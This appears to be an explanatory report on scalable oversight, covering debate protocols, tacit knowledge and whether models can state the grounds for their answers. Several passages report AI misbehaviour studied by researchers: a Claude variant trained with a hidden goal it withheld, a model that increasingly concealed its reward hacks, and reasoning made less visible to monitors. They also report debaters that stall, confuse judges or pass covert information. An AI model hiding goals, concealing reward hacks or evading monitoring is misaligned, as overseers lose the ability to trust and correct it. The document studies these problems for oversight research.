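# Can debate-style training make AI reasoning legible when the reasoner cannot state its grounds?

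## What does it mean for a reasoner to be unable to state its grounds?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research concerned with how people can supervise AI models more capable than themselves. One of its harder problems arises because models, like human experts, often judge well by patterns they have learned from experience and cannot put into words. A reasoner's *grounds* are whatever actually produced its answer, whether or not anyone can describe them. *Inarticulable grounds* are grounds the reasoner uses but cannot state. Researchers have proposed several ways to reveal a model's grounds, including debate, a game in which two copies of a model argue before a judge and earn a reward for winning.

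A puzzle from the December 1914 issue of the *Strand Magazine* makes a convenient test case. It asked readers to find a house in a long street in Louvain. The houses are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. P. C. Mahalanobis, then a student at Cambridge, solved it in a few minutes by trial and error. He then read the puzzle out to his friend, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was stirring a pan over the fire. Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end. It gave the answer for this street and for every other street that has such a house.

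The answer is house 204 in a street of 288, and anyone can check it. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal leaves

n(n + 1)/2 = x²

and with n = 288 and x = 204 both sides come to 41,616. No other street within the limits works. Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions*, an article in an Indian mathematics magazine, gives the neighbouring solutions as house 35 of 49 and house 1,189 of 1,681.

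The check reveals nothing about how the fraction came to Ramanujan. In Mahalanobis's own recollection, which IMSc, the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, has put online, Ramanujan explained that the solution was obviously a continued fraction, that he asked himself which one, and that "the answer came to my mind". Later mathematicians have had to guess. John Butcher's guess, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, is

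3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)))

Cutting this continued fraction off after each term gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204. Each denominator is a house number and each numerator is 2n + 1, so the fourth fraction gives house 204 and n = 288. The more familiar continued fractions for √2 and √8 also lead to 204, but some of their terms have to be discarded. Quanta Magazine's *Solution* (2016) favours the same fraction as Butcher because it is more elegant, but notes that no record exists of the one Ramanujan dictated. Elegance seems weak evidence of what he was thinking. Mahalanobis's memory doesn't settle the question either, because he had forgotten the details, placed two British officers in Paris, and recalled his own solution as the first term, whereas it is the fourth in Butcher's fraction.

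### A right answer, a checkable argument, a faithful account

The story supplies a correct answer and an argument that anyone can check, but not a *faithful* account, meaning one that reports the grounds that actually produced the answer. An *overseer*, the person or weaker model that must decide whether to trust a stronger model's output, might want any of these three, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

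*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an output *legible* when its reader can follow it well enough to spot any error. It treats explaining how the model reasoned as a separate matter, noting that "it is possible to have either without the other". A small example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. A language model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. But a model may write that the third side is 16, then add 13 without comment and get 30. The answer is right, but the argument contains an obvious error, and the written steps cannot be all that produced the answer.

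Suppose someone adds the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question. The model may copy that line as its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The working doesn't show where the wrong answer came from, but it is still legible because any reader who redoes the addition will catch the mistake.

An account can also be faithful when the answer is wrong and there is no argument to check. A person who picks house 100 because it is a round number, and says so, has truthfully stated their grounds. The geometer William Thurston also gave a faithful account of a wrong answer when he was a small boy. His father asked him for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, and he said 5,000. On hearing that he was nearly right, he explained that he had pictured a staircase of squares filling half of a 100-by-100 grid, and had forgotten that the halving line cuts the squares along the middle in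 two. The sum is 5,050. Because his account was faithful, it showed where the error was, and we can use it to predict another, since the same picture would give 50 for the numbers from 1 to 10, which sum to 55.

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They also ask that the steps be sound reasoning, though they concede that a model can reason badly. Thurston's staircase is a reason to leave soundness out of the definition, since his account was accurate because it reproduced his mistake.

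### How a language model comes by its answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text through a network of simple connected units. A language model essentially has to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the prediction is off. Post-training refines the result. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model receives a reward or a penalty for its output and the algorithm makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

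No one writes down a method for the model to follow at either stage. Training produces whatever computation predicts the words correctly or earns the reward. Rewarding the final answer does not directly train the model to describe how it reached that answer.

Many models now write a *chain of thought*, which is text produced while working towards an answer. The report on AI safety illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answers "sugar cube", then reinterprets each line to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A model with a chain of thought first goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "coffee bean".

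The sugar cube's reasons plainly came after the answer. Steps written beforehand can influence the answer, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on sums of up to six digits, using three saved copies of a small open model, one from each successive stage of post-training. Each copy was given the written working of the others. All three gave more correct answers when they used the working of the copy that had gone through reinforcement learning, so the written steps affected the answers, though they may not have fully determined them.

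A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it out. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make less of the "thinking" of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model visible. The technique, called recurrent depth, passes the computation through the same layers of the network several times before the next word appears (吕, 2026, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, Yicai). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest unbroken sequence of computing steps in the company's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring chains of thought is fragile and getting harder, but denied that architectural changes were the cause.

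An overseer who can solve a problem unaided can compare answers with the model, but this isn't possible when the model is stronger than the overseer. Kirchner and colleagues hold that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding how the model reasoned. That is hard to dispute for the house puzzle, where the two-line check is all anyone needs, but many judgements have no such check. Barez and colleagues describe a medical recommendation that rests on a spurious correlation, which the written reasoning leaves out. The model's record may look excellent until a patient arrives for whom the correlation fails, and an overseer who has seen only answers cannot anticipate that failure. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for whatever looks right to the overseer can learn to score well by exploiting the overseer's errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

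One response is to do without intuition. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* recommends first building models that reason carefully and checkably, rather than models with good but inscrutable hunches. But its main example suggests that this could sacrifice capability. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combined a network that proposes promising moves with a search through possible continuations. The network could not give reasons for its proposals, but the essay notes that the search would be computationally intractable without those proposals.

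### Why grounds go unstated

AlphaGo's move-proposing network cannot state its grounds because it can only output moves. Language models are more confusing because they will produce an explanation on request. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is easy to check but is not the method it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text by people who carry, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide. Some of human judgement is also tacit, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher,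 Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate that part from what a program can verify or a person can articulate.

Anthropic estimates that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Dalton's experiments show how hard it is to identify a model's grounds from its internal activity, even for addition. Simple classifiers could read the carries off that activity, but when Dalton altered it to flip a carry, the answer seldom changed as predicted. One method succeeded in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another in none. The interventions may have been too crude, but finding a carry inside the network still does not prove that the answer depended on it.

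Lack of access is the central case of being unable to state one's grounds, but three other situations are easily mistaken for it. In one, the grounds depend on concepts the overseer lacks. Ramanujan could have named his exact continued fraction, but a listener who had never met continued fractions would not have understood him. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, an online discussion of whether reasoning broken into explicit steps could match his intuition, made a similar point about AI. Understanding a theorem-proving program that worked as Ramanujan did might first require a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

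Grounds can also be too long to write out. Archimedes set a problem about a herd of cattle that leads to the same kind of equation as the street puzzle. In 1867 C. F. Meyer tried to solve it with a continued fraction and gave up after 240 steps. The full solution would fill 47 pages. Someone who carries out such a calculation can still defend any line of it on request, unlike someone acting on a hunch.

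Sometimes the reasoner could state its grounds but withholds them. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of catering to the biases of the models that assign rewards in training. The variant was reluctant to disclose this goal when asked directly, although researchers found traces of it inside the network. Training can also produce such withholding by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run that put training pressure on the written reasoning itself. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Since the model had openly described most of its hacks at the start, an inability to describe them is a poor explanation for the increase.

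These situations can look the same to an overseer, because in each the reasoner gives an answer without a usable reason, but they call for different treatment. If a model is withholding its grounds, better incentives or persistent questioning may bring them out. If the overseer lacks a concept, they can learn it, and if a calculation is too long to read in full, they can spot-check it. A reasoner with no access to its grounds cannot report them, even if it is honest, and pressing it for reasons may only produce more explanations like the carried 1.

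## How much of a good judgement resists being put into words?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot state, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot say how they recognised it.

People who cannot explain a judgement often give reasons for it anyway, which makes the problem worse. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people can be unaware of something that influenced them, or aware of it but unaware that it had any effect. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson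 proposed that people work out what would plausibly have caused their choice and report that, rather than observing how they reached it. Giving a false account of one's own reasons while believing it to be true is called *confabulation*.

In a 2005 *Science* paper on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches, even counting those they reported only afterwards. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, as specifically and confidently as they explained their real choices. A listener could not have told the two kinds of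 explanation apart by how they sounded, although the experiment doesn't show that the reasons for the real choices were false.

### When to trust a judgement without its grounds

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's hunch deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitions go wrong, while Klein had long studied firefighters and others with reliable intuitions. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about the situation calls up what the expert has learned from earlier ones.

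An expert's intuition is reliable only if the environment contains cues that predict the outcome and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. An experienced fire commander can meet both conditions when judging whether a building will collapse, but a stock trader cannot, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, since correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. An overseer can use these conditions to assess whether a judgement is likely to be right, but not to identify which cues it rested on.

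When experts cannot state the grounds for a judgement, other people can sometimes identify them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did it, but researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses.

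Some of what a stated rule fails to capture may not be worth capturing. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the scales, to imitate that clinician's diagnoses. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the formulas removed the clinicians' inconsistency. But a rule can predict someone's judgements very well without describing how they reached them, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that the rule is the right explanation.

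### Three ways to predict a judgement

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's judgement is left over once the criteria have been stated as fully as possible. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgements, and built 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. They used decisions people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how readers voted on a short story, instead of hiring raters. Full results exist for 28 of the tasks.

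They compared three predictors. V consists of programs that measure something about the text, such as whether a software change breaks any tests. VA adds criteria stated in words, and a language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion. VAT is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, with the criterion scores as extra input. The idea is that a preference for a text X breaks down as

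P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

where V(X) is the part that programs can check, A(X) is what stated criteria add, T(X) is shared preference that nobody has managed to state, and ε(X) is noise and personal taste. Nothing measures T(X) directly. Spangher and colleagues estimate it as the amount by which VAT predicts better than VA, which they call the *articulability gap*. The amount by which VA predicts better than V is the *verifiability gap*.

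Spangher and colleagues score each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. For votes on short stories posted to Reddit, the programs scored 0.609, the stated criteria brought this to 0.665, and the trained model reached 0.792. The trained model was 0.292 above chance and the stated criteria 0.165, so the criteria captured 57% of the predictable preference and missed 43%. The plus signs in the formula are a simplification, because differences in AUC don't add up as amounts of information do. When they repeated the analysis in bits of information, the predictors ranked in the same order in 40 of 47 comparisons.

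All this depends on having good criteria. Spangher and colleagues searched for them with four automatic methods. In one, a language model sees texts with their outcomes and proposes criteria that would predict those outcomes, then proposes more after seeing the cases the first criteria got wrong. Another finds features that successful texts share and uses a language model to name them. For stories, the most useful criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and sentences that read smoothly aloud.

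A search like this can miss things, so they estimated the value of the missing criteria with *capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they have not yet seen. If most of a new catch is familiar, there is probably little left to find. Here the criteria are the species. Let μ be the share of the last round's proposals that were new, and let G be the improvement in AUC that the search has produced. The criteria already found then account for a share 1 − μ of what the search would propose, and are worth G. Assuming that the search tends to find the valuable criteria first, the remaining share μ is worth no more in proportion, which is at most

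G × μ/(1 − μ)

For the stories, G is 0.015 and μ is 0.367, so the missing criteria could add at most 0.009 to the stated criteria's 0.665. The resulting 0.674 would still be far below 0.792.

The bound is less secure than this suggests. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting their searches short at 30 points and checking whether the later gains stayed within it. A footnote reports that they always did, but the detailed table in the appendix shows the bound holding at 18 points, with two borderline cases and ten failures. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round on the bound held at 13 of 16 points. A harder test added criteria found by three other published methods, and on ten of 13 tasks these improved the predictions by more than the bound allowed.

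Spangher and colleagues responded by pooling all the criteria and then adding the bound. This lowers the average unstated share across the 13 tasks from 38% to 21%, and the share for the stories from 43% to 27%. The lower figures seem to be the better estimate of how much is hard to put into words, but even they may be too high, because no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

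### Which judgements are hardest to state

The gaps vary widely between domains. The table gives each predictor's AUC on one task per domain, before the more generous calculation. The last column is the share of the trained model's improvement over chance that the stated criteria do not account for.

| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | Programs and stated criteria | Trained model | Unstated share |
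|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for a short story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Citations of a research paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Votes for an answer to a mathematics question | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Votes for a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Whether a BBC article was among the most read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
| Whether a US agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
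| Votes for an answer to a programming question | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |

The gaps are widest for creative writing and the assessment of research papers. The gap for BBC articles disappears once the extra criteria and the bound are included. Mathematics belongs here even though a program can check a proof, because the people voting on these answers were judging more than correctness.

The paper's two descriptions of humour are compatible, though they seem to conflict. The introduction groups it with creative writing and peer review, as fields where criteria can state only 61–85% of the preference, while a footnote concludes that jokes can be explained in words after all. Across the five humour tasks with full results, the stated share runs from 68% to 96%. The median is 85%, at the top of the introduction's range, so it fits both descriptions. Humour stands out for how little of it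 a program can check, a median of only 30%.

The 85% figure does not establish that anyone has explained the jokes. One of the strongest criteria was how "viral" or shareable a joke is. A language model that scores a joke for shareability is predicting its success, and a person would learn almost nothing from the score about why the joke is funny. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on who is reading the criteria. They mention food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A written criterion can still leave most of the judgement to whoever applies it, so a small articulability gap does not guarantee that an overseer could follow the reasoning.

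Gaps also tend to be wider where more people contribute to the decision, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. This fits what the sociologist Harry Collins calls *collective tacit knowledge*, norms that a group shares and that change too often for anyone to write down. But the number of people and the other features of the decision process that Spangher and colleagues examined explain only about 15% of the variation.

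Disagreement between groups can also look like tacit knowledge. When Spangher and colleagues predicted which posts the moderators of four Reddit forums would remove, the stated criteria scored 0.606 and the trained model 0.889. When they fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, the scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the gap arose because the forums gave different weights to criteria that were easy to state. Splitting the data into subfields did not help on eight other tasks, so disagreement between groups explains some gaps but not most of them.

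### What happens when stated criteria do the choosing

Developers often train models against written criteria, so it matters what those criteria leave out. On texts written by people, the trained model was a better guide than the stated criteria in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two disagreed about which research paper in a group would be highly cited, the model's choice was right 4.4 times as often.

Spangher and colleagues then used language models to generate 18 responses to each prompt, added the human ones, and ranked the pool with each predictor. On average, the trained model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response was at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. They conclude that selecting more strongly for stated criteria loses more of the unstated preference, and that the reverse is not true.

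The asymmetry makes sense because the trained model receives the criterion scores as input, while the stated criteria take no account of what the model has learned from examples. But selecting with the trained model also gives up something on the stated criteria, though less, because a text at the 70th percentile is some way from the top. "The reverse is not true" is therefore too strong. Spangher and colleagues didn't ask people which of the generated texts they preferred, and they left training against the criteria to future work. Their result is a reason to expect such training to lose unstated preferences, but it doesn't show that this happens.

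### Is the gap really tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues argue by ruling out other explanations for the gap, and they say they have not shown that it is tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds.

The stated criteria may do worse than the trained model because the language model scores them poorly. Combining the scores of seven models improved the AUC by at most 0.005 on the two tasks where this was tried. Rewriting the instructions to suit each model helped more, by up to 0.05 for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. That raised the stated criteria's AUC to 0.694, against 0.777 for the trained model. A better scoring model would probably narrow some gaps but not close them.

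Confounds are a more serious worry, because the trained model may have learned something that predicts success but has nothing to do with quality. For the short stories, the time of posting and the position in the thread predicted votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the model that read the stories. Comparing only stories posted at a similar point in the thread shrank the gap by about 30%. In a stricter test, Spangher and colleagues removed from the trained model's score everything that varied with a known confound. The model then beat the stated criteria on only three of 13 tasks, including story votes and citations. This test is too harsh, since it also removes real quality that varies with a confound, as when longer stories are better. They treat the other ten results as uninformative, which seems fair, but the evidence for those gaps is then weaker than it appears from the headline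 figures.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether what the stated criteria missed could be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, and they trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. It scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a predictor trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the stated criteria, so the descriptions closed 77% of the gap between the criteria and the full stories. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference. Most of the features readers responded to can therefore be described in a few plain sentences. The descriptions mainly left unstated how those features combine to make a story people like, which the predictor still had to learn from examples.

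These tests measure only how well verdicts can be predicted. They don't show what went on in the readers' minds or in the trained model. Even if the gap were zero, the stated criteria might be like Goldberg's formulas, which predicted the clinicians' diagnoses but didn't describe how the clinicians made them.

### A model that explains its own addition

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. In the clearest example, Claude added 36 and 59 and wrongly said that it had carried the 1. Anthropic's detailed report of the experiment, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traces the last digit of the answer to something like a memorised table. Parts of the network respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they favour an answer ending in 5.

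Claude's explanation fits what Nisbett and Wilson proposed about people. It was a plausible theory of how someone would do the sum, but it was wrong about how Claude did it. We don't need to assume that Claude was hiding anything.

Unlike the grounds for the story votes, Claude's method is not hard to express. Anthropic's researchers could describe it in ordinary language once they had traced the activity inside the network. But Claude, like the nurses, could not state its grounds when simply asked.

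## How are debate and cross-examination meant to expose a reasoner's grounds?

Debate is an attempt to learn more from a model's words, without looking inside the network, by giving an equally capable opponent a reason to attack them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions whose answers people can't work out or check unaided.

### The rules of the game

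Their simplest version goes as follows.

1. Two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

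Over many debates, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior tends to win. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without the arguments, so a user might never see the reasoning that debate is supposed to bring out.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying debater will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds. Debate also depends on its judge. Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that it may amplify a good judge's abilities and a poor judge's biases.

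The running example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins, even though the debaters haven't stated every reason to go there, such as the beaches.

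The full case for Bali is a branching tree of arguments and replies, far too large to show to anyone. But Alice presumably raised the passport because she thought it was her best objection. If it fails, her weaker ones would probably have failed too, so a single line of argument is evidence about the whole tree. This inference only works if the debaters can predict which arguments will win. If Alice overlooks a decisive objection, the judge learns nothing about it.

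Suppose Bob thought of Bali because of a pattern he had picked up from thousands of travellers' reviews. The exchange about passports would have gone the same way, because Bob was answering Alice's objection and the rules didn't require him to say why he had thought of Bali.

### Finding one false number

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how much a single line of argument can settle. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes up to an enormous number is very slow. As a small example, suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Bob disputes this, so she has to say how many of the nine are in each half of the range. Bob picks a half in which her number is wrong, and she divides that half in the same way.

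| Range in dispute | Alice's total | True total | How Alice divides her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 6 to 8, and 1 from 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is not prime, and 10 is |

Alice's two numbers must add up to her previous total, so if that total is false, at least one of them is too. After four halvings she is left claiming that 10 is prime. The judge, who until now has only had to add small numbers, sees that 10 is 2 × 5 and rules against her. Doubling the range adds only one more halving, so about 30 halvings would be enough for a billion numbers. If Alice had truthfully said eight and divided it correctly, Bob would have had no false number to challenge.

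This debate gives the judge the right verdict and an argument that is easy to check, but it doesn't show how Alice arrived at nine. She might have miscounted, used a formula that estimates the number of primes, or lied. She may not have thought about the range from 6 to 10 until Bob made her.

### What the theory promises

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the question. *Polynomial* growth stays within a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. *Exponential* growth is much faster, because each extra symbol can double the work. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes belongs to it, because a program can go through the numbers one by one and store only the running total.

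To see what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can settle only questions that are quick to answer. If a debater supplies some evidence x, H can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If an opponent can then make a reply y, the answer to a question q is yes when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

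Alice wins if there is a statement she can make that holds up against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge settle harder questions. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer through a polynomial-length debate, provided both debaters play optimally.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake, and they don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters have to learn from the verdicts which arguments the judge will accept. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn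 the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

In this model, each wrong verdict by the judge can cause many mistakes by the learner. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. They also think AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not than mainly from computing power. If so, the PSPACE result addresses a different difficulty from the one posed by grounds that a reasoner cannot state.

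Later theory assumes less computing power but still needs debaters who can spell out their reasoning. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation. A key limitation they name is that the models must be able to write out reasoning that people could, with enough care, judge to be correct. In the protocol that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, but the debater making the claim must begin by breaking it into sub-claims. A debater with only a hunch might be unable to do this.

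The theory also shows how little a judge needs to see. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. This saves an overseer a lot of time. But the judge learns little from 23 bits about how the whole computation works, and Alice could have reached her answer by another route before writing this one out.

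### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see an image that the judge cannot. One debater claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels. The judge is a neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It picks whichever claimed digit better fits the revealed pixels. The table shows how often the judge chose the true digit.

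| Pixels revealed | No debate, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must keep to its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column describes the game as its designers intended it. Holding the liar to one digit helps because the honest debater can then look for pixels that distinguish, say, a 4 from a 9. The comparison with random pixels is fairly demanding because an image counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. When liars won, they had usually claimed an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a gap in it.

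The gains are large, but the conditions were unusually favorable to honesty. Neither debater could lie about a pixel. They also didn't have to learn how to debate, because a search program chose their pixels by testing thousands of continuations on the judge itself.

Neither debater had any grounds to reveal, because the experimenters assigned one the true digit and the other a false one, and the search found the pixels most likely to persuade the judge. The experiment is evidence that debate can help a weak judge reach the right answer, but it didn't test whether debate reveals how a model recognised a digit.

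### Who won, and why

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with the board game Go. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. If it recommends a move, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, and the two copies can take turns until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. If both copies play well, the result is evidence about the original move.

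The novice still doesn't know why the move was good. Irving and colleagues make a similar point in discussing a version of debate in which the judge would have to assess each statement separately. They write that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but finds it hard to say which moves were mistakes, even with the complete game to look at.

An expert might learn more from the record, for example that the move prevented an invasion much later in the game. That would be a good reason to play it, but it may not have been AlphaZero's reason. Playing the game out shows a move's consequences, which may be quite different from the features of the position that led the network to favour it.

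Even when debaters give reasons in ordinary language instead of moves, the transcript need not show the judge why an answer is correct. Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained this in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The judge has to assume that unchallenged statements are true, because a good opponent would have challenged them otherwise. So the judge may be able to check only the small part of the argument that the debaters ended up disputing.

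Even when the verdict is correct, a debater also has some choice about which arguments to use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this in a formal model in which one debater reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge reports that are too inaccurate. The first debater can shift its reports slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and over many rounds these shifts can convey a good deal to the judge about some unrelated matter. A debater can therefore win honestly while choosing its words for a purpose the judge doesn't know about.

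### Arguing about ice

Language models were not yet good enough to hold such debates in 2019, so researchers at OpenAI had people play the debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their work from the second half of that year. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer and another defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

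Barnes and colleagues wanted debaters whose answers came from understanding a problem, not just from having seen what happens. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, the toy springs, because videos showed clearly what a slinky does but the debaters could find no convincing explanation of why. The researchers decided to avoid such questions, since they did not expect debate to work when a debater could offer only empirical evidence. This was sensible for testing the rules of debate, but it left out the experts most relevant to this report's question, those who are reliably right but cannot explain how.

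Early debates had few rules and went badly, even when intelligent judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking their own. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found that debaters have reasons to confuse the judge or stall even in a very simple formal model of debate.

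Barnes and colleagues therefore structured debates much like the halving of the prime numbers. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. The next round covers only one of the disputed objections. This continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide.

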